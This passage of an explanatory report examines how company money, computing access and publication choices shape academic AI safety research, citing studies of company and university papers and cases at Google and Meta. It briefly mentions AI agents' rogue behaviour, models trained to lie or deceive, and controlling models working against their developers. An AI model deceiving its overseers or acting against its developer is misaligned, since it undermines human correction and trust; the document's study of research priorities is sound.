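Academics can avoid several of these problems by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and they can apply for free computing to run them. A researcher can keep using a saved copy even if the developer withdraws the model, pays no charge per answer, and can inspect or change any part of the model. Some open models also perform well for their size. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches the company model Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters.

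A model with 32 billion parameters suits a university well because it fits on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 64 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 such chips, just to load. At the 2024 price of $19,000 each, the chips would cost $475,000. Storing the parameters less precisely would reduce the number of chips needed, but it would also alter the model under study. A group may therefore be free to download the largest open models but lack the hardware to run them.

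Shared computing can close part of that gap. The National AI Research Resource, which the NSF and other US agencies have run as a pilot since January 2024, lets researchers apply for time on government supercomputers and for computing that companies donate. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, opened a free cluster of 256 A100s for safety researchers. If all 256 worked on one job without loss of speed, they could train the 6.9-billion-parameter model in about two and a half days. Many groups share the cluster, but even a fraction of it makes such experiments practical.

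Tomás (2025) reported in *UK boosts AI ambitions with $1.3B investment* that the British government had committed about £1 billion to AI research computing by 2030. One of the machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,500 Nvidia chips. This capacity is for all kinds of AI research, not only safety.

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing power specifically for AI safety research. It values the donation at $50 million a year for five years and will deliver it through British cloud partners. Most is for the wider research community, and a portion goes to Imperial College London and the two new fundamental AI laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* links the pledge to growing scrutiny of AI safety after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed rogue behaviour by AI agents.

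Nvidia's donation, nominally worth $50 million a year, is more than the estimated $40 million that philanthropists gave to technical safety research at all universities in 2025. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s from a cloud provider at about $650,000 for five years, or $130,000 a year. At that rate the donation would cover roughly 3,100 chips, enough to give 770 researchers four chips each around the clock. British universities may not have 770 people who do this kind of work, and the donation pays no salaries. Employing that many doctoral students at the American cost of $91,000 a year each would take another $70 million a year. Unless other funders pay for more people, there could be far too few researchers to use all the chips.

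Nvidia also restricts the pledged computing power to "agentic safety and security", meaning the safety of AI systems that take actions on their own. That is a broad and important subject, and Nvidia has less reason than a frontier AI company to avoid unwelcome findings about particular models. But researchers studying questions unrelated to agents will either go without or add agents to their proposals. This is a mild form of company influence, and it would be fairly easy to measure by comparing what British safety researchers study before and after the computing power becomes available.

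### Which questions need a frontier model

How much the remaining gap matters depends on the research question. Some of the most open-ended work needs very little computing power, but some narrow projects cannot be done without a company's help.

| Question | What the researcher needs | Can a university group study it? |
|---|---|---|
| Under what conditions would a training method produce an honest model? | Mathematics and small experiments | Yes |
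| Can a detector catch lies that a model has been trained to tell? | An open-weight model and a few chips | Yes |
| Does leaving hazardous text out of the training data keep a model from learning it? | At least two models trained from scratch | Up to about a billion parameters alone, and larger on a shared cluster |
| Does a company's product resist misuse? | Access to the product and permission to attack it | Only as far as the company's terms allow |
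| Does a leading closed model recognise that it is being tested? | Its answers, and preferably its internal workings | From its answers only, unless the company helps |
| Why did a leading closed model acquire a certain habit? | Its training data, code and earlier versions | Not without the company |

Answering the third question fairly requires training one model with the hazardous text and another without it. At 6.9 billion parameters, the pair would occupy eight A100s for 154 days, and a third model to test a different filter would bring the total to 231 days. A laboratory that owns one eight-A100 machine could train all three, but this would occupy the machine for most of a year.

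Even when small models can be used to study a question, the answers may not hold for larger ones. Some abilities appear only in large models, and some faults, such as offensive output, can get worse with size. A lie detector that works on a model with seven billion parameters might fail on one that is much better at lying. Researchers can look for a trend by testing open models of several sizes, but the trend may not continue beyond the largest model they can run.

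The same doubt applies to research on supervising systems more capable than people. A university can imitate this situation by having a small open model supervise a larger one, but only while the researchers know more than either model.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public computing resources go first to research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety and uncertain projects with a high potential reward. They also recommend structured access, under which outsiders can examine a company's model within agreed limits. For example, a researcher could develop a lie detector on an open model, then have the company run it on a closed one and send back the results. She would never see the closed model's parameters, and the company would give up little more than an engineer's time. She and the company would have to agree beforehand that she may publish the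 results, whatever they are.

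## Comparisons of what companies and universities publish

Papers are the easiest evidence of what researchers chose to study, since anyone can collect and count them. Studies that compare company papers with university papers usually find that the two cover different topics. But most of these studies describe only what companies study themselves, so they don't show whether companies influence what others study.

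### How the studies work

Researchers collect papers from a database or from companies' own websites. They classify each paper as company or university work by its authors' employers, sort the papers by topic, and compare each topic's share of company papers with its share of university papers. Every step involves a choice that can change the result. For example, if two authors of a paper work at OpenAI and two at Stanford, one study will count it as a company paper, another will count it as half a paper for each sector, and another will put it in a separate group for joint work.

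Sorting by topic is the hardest step. A keyword search can return papers that use the search term in an unrelated sense. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paper on "proportional fairness" in sharing a Wi-Fi network. Trained classifiers and language models make fewer such mistakes, but their results still depend on the definition their users give them.

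The definition of safety can reverse a comparison even if nobody misclassifies a single paper. Suppose a company publishes 100 AI papers and a university publishes 400:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 16 |
| Evaluation | 6 | 16 |
| Bias and effects on society | 4 | 64 |
| Everything else | 80 | 304 |

If safety means alignment and evaluation, it accounts for 16 percent of the company's papers and 8 percent of the university's. If it also includes bias and effects on society, the shares are 20 percent for the company and 24 percent for the university. The university publishes more safety papers under either definition, so an analyst who counted papers instead of comparing shares could report that universities do most of the safety research.

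### Safety papers from five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of what companies and universities publish on AI safety. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). A keyword search removed about half of the papers. A language model then removed most of the rest, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories. When a paper had authors at several institutions, each institution received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

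After this adjustment, the leading companies had the equivalent of 255 safety papers and the leading universities had 438. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers, at about 16 percent compared with 12 percent for the universities.

Company research concentrated on alignment and testing. Companies published little on policy, the safety of AI agents, or the effects of products already in use. Universities gave more attention to ethics and bias, including research on whether models treat people differently by race, gender or income.

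The two leading company categories, alignment and testing, are broad. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making a system helpful to its users as well as studying whether it deceives them. Testing includes ordinary performance benchmarks. A paper on making a chatbot more polite and a paper on detecting hidden goals could both count as alignment, though the first is close to product development and the second addresses one of the field's most open-ended questions. The categories therefore cannot show whether companies prefer narrow projects.

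Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. They found that 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with any of these subjects. The rates below are their counts divided by each sector's total output.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
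| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, phishing and spam | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about false statements and coding errors at twice the universities' rate. This fits the economic argument that companies invest in safety when they can keep the benefit. Misinformation mostly harms people who are not the company's customers, and universities wrote about it at almost three times the companies' rate. The counts are small, however, and the companies' 16 per 1,000 represents only 24 papers.

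The keywords also miss relevant work, so the true totals are probably higher in both sectors. For example, the search for medical papers used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper on diagnosing patients that contained none of these terms.

Strauss and colleagues describe companies as severely neglecting research on deployed systems, but universities do only slightly better. Neither sector published a paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, although users' families had already sued one chatbot company over such harms. After examining the testing papers more closely, the researchers estimated that 15 to 35 percent dealt substantially with systems in use, split about evenly between companies and universities. Academics have a good reason to avoid the subject, since only the companies have records of what users ask and how the models respond.

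Company papers received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. These totals can depend on a single paper. The dataset was missing the approximately 13,000 citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback. Including them would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research by almost three-quarters.

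The data are also uneven because Strauss and colleagues added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but did not search Meta's. They sorted the papers with language models made by OpenAI, one of the companies under study, and do not report having people check the labels. A shift of a few percentage points between categories would mean little in these data, but the concentration on alignment and testing is large enough to be believable.

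### What three leading companies study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses narrower categories, which show differences within alignment research. It covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigns each to the approach that fitted it best. Of these, 31 were about improving training from human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations.

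The remaining 11 papers covered other topics. Three were about honesty, three about whether models seek power, and two about removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Two were about designs that are safe from the start, for example because of a mathematical proof. Only one was about building a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to test safety methods on it. No papers were mainly about the safety of several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

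Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research could benefit a company through its reputation, the regulations it must meet and the usefulness of its products. Training with human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, which may explain why it had the most papers. The researchers expected companies to keep doing little work on interacting systems, safe designs and deliberately flawed models, and suggested that these areas might progress slowly without outside money. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has since begun to fund safe designs, the sort of gap that a public funder would be expected to fill under the theory.

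Interpretability fits this commercial pattern less well. Almost a quarter of the papers were about it, although much of this research is far from use in any product. The largest category also includes research on debate between AI systems, which Delaney and colleagues consider too undeveloped to help with current products. They left the values of company staff out of their analysis, but note that all three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks. Staff values could explain some of the research with no obvious commercial use.

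The study counted no university papers, so it cannot show that companies neglect a topic more than academics do. A coding error also affected the results of the first version by wrongly excluding some relevant papers, and a corrected version appeared in September 2024. The study found no papers on AI control, but this has probably changed, since control is among the AI Forge topics that companies helped to define.

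### Research on the ethics of AI

A much larger comparison seems to contradict the finding that companies give safety a bigger share of their papers than universities do. Ahmed and colleagues studied "responsible AI", meaning research on the ethical and social implications of AI. They gathered 679,919 papers from companies with at least one AI patent and more than five million from 100 leading universities, all peer-reviewed and published between 2010 and 2022. Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, only 34.5 percent (about 179) had published on responsible AI. Responsible AI made up a smaller share of AI research at the 100 most active companies than at the universities.

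The findings conflict mostly because the two studies cover different companies and topics. Strauss and colleagues looked at five of the largest producers of AI models, whereas Ahmed and colleagues averaged over a hundred companies, many of which buy or adapt AI for other products. Google, IBM and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates similar to those of elite universities. The average company publishes little about the effects of AI on society, but a few companies could still publish a good deal on alignment.

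The definition also favours universities. Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifier on papers from three conferences devoted mainly to ethics and fairness, and the classifier used the name of a paper's journal or conference. A paper on deceptive models at a general machine learning conference was therefore less likely to count than one on biased hiring software at an ethics conference. Restricting the data to peer-reviewed work would also exclude safety research that companies publish only on their websites. The result seems reliable within their definition, because a keyword search and a separate language model produced the same pattern.

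Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 391 responsible AI papers written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by academics. Company papers concentrated on bias, fairness and explaining a model's decisions. Academics wrote more about moral questions, human rights and environmental costs. Both sectors wrote about privacy. Company papers still covered a narrower range when compared with a random sample of 400 academic papers, so the smaller number of company papers does not fully explain the difference.

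The topics companies publish on are more technical and easier to build into a product. Explaining a model's decisions can also help a company meet regulations. A related 2026 patent study, cited in the revised paper by Ahmed and colleagues, suggests that companies may publish on responsible AI more for regulatory or reputational reasons than to improve products. Either motive could lead a company to fund useful work, but neither would give it much reason to ask whether it should sell a product at all.

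Company researchers account for a small share of the literature but are prominent in it. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three ethics conferences had at least one company author, and six had only company authors. From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with a company author stayed between about 20 and 23 percent at these conferences and rose from 29 to 37 percent at the leading general AI conferences.

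### AI research as a whole

Studies of all AI research cover many more papers than the safety studies but contain less about safety. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the diversity of preprints, meaning how many topics they covered and how evenly they were spread across those topics. It found that diversity had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, health and the ethics of AI.

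A narrow field is risky because a popular method may turn out to have serious flaws after everyone has stopped developing alternatives. Klinger and colleagues compare this with cars, where the combustion engine displaced steam and electric designs long before people understood the environmental damage it caused. For AI safety, the similar risk is that deep learning proves hard to make reliable and nobody has a good substitute.

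*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared subjects by matching papers' keywords with an expert list of AI terms. Papers with a company author accounted for about 7 percent of all matches. In computer vision their share was more than twice as high, and it was also above average in machine learning and language processing. They accounted for hardly any matches in the theoretical foundations of AI. In AI ethics their share was close to 7 percent, so this method showed no difference between the sectors, whereas Ahmed and colleagues found a clear one. Matching ethics keywords does not distinguish papers that measure bias from papers about whether a use of AI is morally acceptable.

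The same study found that AI papers written only at companies since 2012 had an average of 83.6 citations, compared with about 17 for papers written only at universities. Google accounted for much of the difference. Without Google, Microsoft and Facebook, the company average fell to 24.3. In electrical engineering, companies and universities had similar citation counts, which suggests that the companies' lead is specific to AI.

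*Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane's 2021 doctoral thesis, analyses highly cited machine learning papers from the leading conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. She and five colleagues published the analysis in 2022 as *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They recorded each paper's stated reasons for its work, along with any company authors or funding. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), the original sample had 100 papers, and performance, meaning how well a method does on some measure, was a value in 87 percent of them. Other common values were efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalise to new data.

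A field that rewards performance will favour narrow projects, because a higher score is easy to check. But 87 of the 100 papers in the sample valued performance, so this value can hardly be confined to papers with company ties. If the sample was split evenly between the earlier and later years, at least 37 of the 50 papers from 2008 and 2009 valued performance, even if all 13 exceptions were from those years. Companies were much less prominent in AI research then. The preference for measurable results may have helped companies enter the field as much as it resulted from their arrival.

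*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this approach by using software to identify values in abstracts from different parts of computer science over time. It leaves for future work whether those values vary with a paper's funding source, the comparison most directly relevant to company influence.

### Research that companies keep to themselves

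All of these studies use published work as a guide to what companies research, but companies have many reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues list several. A safety technique may also make a model more capable, so publishing it would help the company's competitors. Details of a defence can help attackers get around it, and some results could be useful to foreign governments. Staff may not want to spend weeks turning an internal result into a paper.

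Records of how people use a product can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and Strauss and colleagues argue that another reason companies keep these records private is to avoid lawsuits. If so, companies are most likely to keep secret their research on harm from products already in use, a subject that seems rare in their papers.

These reasons apply to some topics much more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively safe to publish, whereas some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep secret. Suppose a company completes 100 safety studies in a year, 40 on interpretability and 60 on how customers misuse its product. If it publishes 30 of the interpretability studies and 6 of the misuse studies, interpretability makes up 83 percent of its papers but only 40 percent of its research. An outsider counting papers would wrongly conclude that the company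 neglects misuse, its main subject.

The counts even leave out some work that companies make public. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model. Ahmed and colleagues note that their publication counts leave out practical work such as a free IBM toolkit with more than 70 fairness measures.

Companies may also be publishing less than they used to. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, which lack DeepMind's commercial reasons for secrecy, so part of the decline may have another cause, such as a delay in adding recent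 papers to the database.

Companies' unpublished research makes claims about their priorities less certain, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the public knows too little. A professor who wants to know how often chatbots give patients dangerous advice cannot learn this from a study that a company keeps private. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted academics limited access to records of how their systems are used, with privacy protections and some protection from liability. This would help academics study deployed products, whether or not companies have already studied the same questions privately.

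### Why a difference in topics is weak evidence of influence

Specialisation alone could produce most of the differences these studies found. Companies have the computing power and user data that some projects need, while universities employ philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. A funder might want the two sectors to study different things, and Delaney and colleagues wrote their survey partly to help outside funders avoid duplicating company research.

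Company influence on academics should make university research more like company research. Suppose 10 percent of company papers and 4 percent of university papers are about training with human feedback. If company grants then lead some professors to switch to that subject, the university figure might rise to 7 percent. A later study would find half the difference between the sectors, even though company influence had grown. The large differences in research on ethics therefore suggest that academics have kept some independence.

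The most worrying evidence is the overlap between what universities and companies study. Ahmed and colleagues found that papers written only by academics and papers written only by company researchers had largely similar themes at the ten leading general AI conferences. This would be expected if companies set the agenda. But the similarity could also arise because the conferences have a single pool of reviewers, who may favour the same kinds of paper from either group, or because both groups work on whatever seems most promising.

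Färber and Tampakis report that Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding found academic papers trailing company papers by about two years in mentions of fashionable machine learning topics. Hagendorff and Meding's data came from three conferences between 2015 and 2019. In responsible AI, companies sometimes took up topics after academics had introduced them, according to Ahmed and colleagues. So companies seem to lead on methods that need data and computing power, and academics on social questions. The two-year lag does not prove that companies influenced academics, because companies with better equipment could reach a promising idea sooner and academics could arrive at it later for their own reasons.

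A field can narrow without any company influence if researchers pursue what looks promising. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and working on an alternative. Each has a strong incentive to improve the dominant one, although society would benefit from more variety. Public grants for deep learning would add to this problem, just as private ones would.

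Shared beliefs may also matter. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' focus on alignment partly to a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic risks from AI. They say this philosophy later spread to universities through places such as Russell's centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, which is not an AI company, funded the launch of that centre. If academics there study the same questions as Anthropic, the reason may be a common outlook and philanthropic support. Strauss and colleagues do not test their explanation against others.

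Studies that follow researchers instead of papers come closer to separating selection from treatment. Färber and Tampakis describe work by Juan Mateos-Garcia and others on scientists who moved from universities to companies. Deep learning researchers and those with more citations were more likely to move, which is a selection effect. After the move, their citations rose at first, which could be a treatment effect of better resources or a famous employer. The same approach could be used to study research topics and academics who stay at their universities. Papers often list their funders, and similar professors without company money could serve as a comparison.

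## Studies and cases of company money in university research

At four leading universities, about half of the computer science professors whose funding sources are publicly known have received money directly from a large technology company. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found this using professors' websites and CVs, so it counts funded professors rather than funded papers.

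### Company ties among computer scientists

The study covers 267 research professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether each professor had received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A wider measure also counted company support during a professor's training and any past work for a company, including internships and consulting. Many professors had published too little about their funding for the pair to classify them.

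| Professors | Number | Direct company funding, where known | Direct company funding, as a share of all | Any financial tie, where known | Any financial tie, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 267 | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Those working on AI | 135 | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The percentages "where known" probably overstate how common ties are, because one line on a website can confirm that a professor has had a company grant, while ruling one out takes a fairly complete CV. The overall share would be 29 percent if none of the 118 unclassified professors had direct funding and 73 percent if all of them had.

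Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise that direct company funding is more common among professors who write about ethics than among computer scientists in general. But it is equally common among AI researchers as a whole, so companies may be funding AI research in general rather than favouring ethics. The ethics figure is also based on only 33 people, and reclassifying two of them would change it by six percentage points.

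The wider measure counts an internship from fifteen years ago the same as a current grant that pays for half a laboratory. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he once interned at Google, so he would have a tie by his own definition. The study counts old ties because repeated, friendly exposure to a company's views might lead a researcher to adopt them. That is plausible, but the study has no data on whether it happens.

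Many professors have more than one company sponsor. The largest company funder had supported 44 of the 77 professors with direct funding, and the six largest had supported a combined 118, counting each professor once per company. A professor with three sponsors can risk annoying one of them, but having several protects her less if the question she wants to study is unwelcome to all three.

### The comparison with tobacco

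Abdalla and Abdalla interpret these ties by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

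Much of this research was good science. The council could distort the field without funding false results, because honest work on the general biology of cancer occupied scientists who might otherwise have studied cigarettes. This is the most relevant part of the comparison for AI safety, where people also worry that some questions go unstudied.

The tobacco companies had four aims in funding universities: to look responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence scientists' questions, and to find sympathetic academics. Abdalla and Abdalla give examples of things technology companies do that could serve each aim. For instance, they found that from 2015 to 2019 all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS had an organiser with a current or recent tie to one of these technology companies.

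The evidence about technology companies' motives is much weaker than the evidence about tobacco companies' motives. Litigation forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, and *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* attributes what is known about their methods to these documents. No such archive exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore claim only that the companies' money distorts research, whether or not the companies intend it to. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for its emotional effect, because early readers had been reluctant to believe that funding could sway research at all.

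They acknowledge other differences. Technology companies have probably done society more good than harm, and the harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. Academics also often need a company's cooperation to study its systems, whereas they could buy cigarettes and study them without a tobacco company's help.

A list of rejected proposals would make the comparison easier to test. Suppose a company funds 20 of 80 proposals on making models faster (25 percent) and one of 20 on how chatbots harm teenagers (5 percent). Unless the proposals on teenagers were much worse, the company is steering the field. An outsider who sees only the 21 funded proposals cannot tell whether the company favored one topic or few researchers applied to study the other.

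### A conference on fairness in AI

Companies can also support a field by paying for its meetings. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, examined the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Six of the eleven sponsors they list for 2021 were technology companies, and most of the others were charitable foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation. Microsoft sponsored the 2022 meeting and had 17 papers accepted there (Microsoft, 2022).

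Young and colleagues argue that the FAccT conference gives companies a reputation for ethics while giving little space to people harmed by their products. Some participants said in a survey for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) that company influence made them uneasy. But company scientists may be on a committee for their expertise, and the lists of sponsors and committee members do not show which papers the conference would have accepted without company involvement.

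One paper from the 2021 conference provides more direct evidence. Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring tests, set the criteria for a discrimination audit of its product and paid researchers at Northeastern University to carry it out. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

The auditors used a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50 percent of men pass a test, for example, at least 40 percent of women should pass. Pymetrics's product met this standard, and the company later advertised it as "independently audited".

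The researchers disclosed the payment and the limits on their work. They stated that they had complete independence and that the company had not altered their methods or results. Young and colleagues concede that the result might have been the same without the company's money, but they doubt, without direct evidence, that the paper would have been published if the product had failed.

Their stronger objection is to the audit's question. The audit could be entirely accurate and still not address other meanings of fairness or how a rejected applicant can challenge the decision. The company chose what to check and got a narrow project with a checkable result. Reviewers may not have known this, because the conference hid authors' names and did not require full funding disclosures during review.

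### Sponsorship in other sciences

Medicine and nutrition have much longer records of company sponsorship than AI. According to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 studies of how company sponsorship affects research agendas. In 19 of them, researchers compared the topics of studies with different sponsors and found that companies favour work on things they can sell. Food companies tend to pay for research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, which helps them market manufactured products containing those nutrients.

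Fabbri and colleagues also studied research projects sponsored by the food industry. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, the main result was that 40 percent of the projects concerned physical inactivity and 10 percent concerned highly processed food. Both cause poor health, but only research on highly processed food threatens the sponsors' sales.

These comparisons can't separate selection from treatment, because food companies may simply have found scientists who already studied exercise.

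Internal documents are better evidence of a sponsor's intentions, and seven of the 36 studies used them. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes documents from 1959 to 1971 on the sugar industry's dental research. The industry paid for research on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, which drew attention away from efforts to get people to eat less sugar. The vaccine project was ambitious and uncertain, so a sponsor can fund adventurous research and still steer researchers away from an awkward question.

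However, the documents come from an unusual group of companies. Lisa Bero explains in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that researchers have used documents released in legal settlements, first with tobacco companies and then with drug and chemical companies. Companies that end up in court over their products may behave worse than most.

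The other ten studies relied on surveys and interviews. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes a general weakness of such evidence, which is that people can describe a sponsor's demands but may not notice subtler pressures on their choices. It also reports that earlier studies disagree on whether industry links have significantly skewed academic agendas.

Hottenrott and Lawson surveyed science and engineering research units at German universities and found that those with industry money were more likely to get ideas from the private sector. Companies may have influenced the units' choice of topics, or professors who already talked to companies may have been better at getting grants from them.

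*The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues that "industry bias" is an unhelpful idea, because any funder's sponsorship can damage research through the same mechanisms. Those funders would include the few foundations that dominate philanthropic funding for AI safety.

### Evidence in companies' favour

Company money seems to have made research in one field of biology more adventurous. The sociologist James Evans studied more than 18,000 articles on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant that geneticists use as a model for other plants. He mapped the articles by theme, method and citations and then compared their funding sources, according to *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), a University of Chicago summary.

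Articles with government funding clustered around established ideas, while those with company funding more often explored new combinations of genes, new techniques or processes that nobody had studied. Evans attributed the difference to how each funder chooses projects. Other scientists review proposals for government grants, so applicants have little reason to depart from accepted theories. Companies want a profitable discovery and care little whether it fits a theory.

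This contradicts the simple claim that companies narrow research and supports the explanation based on reviewers' caution. But Evans also thought that companies led scientists "to know less about more". He warned that if company money replaced too much government money, a field could lose theoretical depth and the patient work of confirming results.

AI safety needs both kinds of research, so Evans's finding does not settle which funder would serve it better. A search for unknown ways in which models fail might suit a company that wants surprises, but a theory of when a model will be honest requires the sort of work he found companies less interested in. Unlike a seed company, which has no reason to fear the discovery of a new gene, an AI company may not welcome the discovery of a new fault in its product, especially if the university publishes it before the company can fix it.

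Evidence from inventions also favours companies. Brian Wright and colleagues analysed two decades of records on more than 12,000 inventions from the University of California's nine campuses and three associated national laboratories. According to Penn State's *Industry-sponsored academic research promotes innovation, study finds*, inventions with company sponsors led to more patents and licences than those with only federal funding. Later patents cited the company-sponsored inventions an average of 12.8 times and the federally funded ones 5.6 times.

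The university granted exclusive licences on 74 percent of the licensed company-sponsored inventions and 76 percent of the publicly funded ones. Half of the exclusive licences on company-sponsored inventions went to firms other than the sponsor. The researchers had expected companies to keep exclusive control of the inventions they paid for, which is a common fear about company money. The results are strong evidence against it, at least at one large university system. They also suggest that other firms get a good deal of the benefit, as Nelson and Arrow would expect.

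The study is less informative about research agendas, because it starts from inventions that scientists reported to their university. A project on whether a product is safe to sell would seldom produce a patent, so the records would not show whether sponsorship had encouraged such projects or driven them out. Companies may also choose the laboratories most likely to invent something, which would raise the citation figures even if the money had no effect. Wright and colleagues warned against using their results to relax oversight, particularly of product trials. FoodNavigator's *Can industry-backed academic inventions spur increased innovation?* (2014) quotes them on how tobacco, food and drug companies have manipulated research questions and suppressed unfavourable findings.

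In a 2005 study, Magnus Gulbrandsen and Jens-Christian Smeby surveyed professors in Norway and found that those with industry funding published more than those without it and described their work as more applied. Productive professors may attract more company money, so the survey doesn't show that the money made them productive. In *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity* (2010), Hottenrott and Thorwarth found that industry funding improved the applied research of professors in Germany, as measured by patent citations, but warned that relying on it more heavily could harm science in the long run by reducing publications.

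The Norwegian result is compatible with worries about company influence. A professor who gives up one slow, open-ended project to publish four applied papers becomes more productive by the survey's measure, but someone concerned about neglected questions would count the change as a loss.

### Google, Meta and OpenAI

The best-known disputes over technology companies and research involve the companies' own staff or data rather than ordinary grants to professors, but they show what companies did when results could embarrass them.

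In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" to its usual checks on its scientists' papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race or political affiliation. A senior manager told researchers to take care to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on content recommendation systems, but added that this did not mean hiding real problems.

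In the same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn or for the names of Google employees to be removed from it. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research on reducing the harms it described. He also defended the company's support for work on AI ethics and promised to improve the review process.

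Young and colleagues call Google's conduct an attempt to censor criticism of its business. The paper still appeared at the fairness conference in 2021, because some of its authors worked at the University of Washington and did not need Google's permission. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that grants to universities may go through similar public relations checks, but they give no evidence that this happens.

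Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, invited university researchers to collaborate on studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. The company did not pay them and promised not to restrict their questions or conclusions. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political polarisation over three months.

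The project had an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Writing in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", as a model for future collaborations. Meta's staff handled the raw data, partly to protect users' privacy, so the academics depended on them to explain what data existed and what was possible, and could not ask for records they didn't know the company kept.

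Meta maintained that the academics had been free to reach and publish their own conclusions. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that the main features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. The research covered three months around one election, which is a short test of that claim because people had been using the platforms for years.

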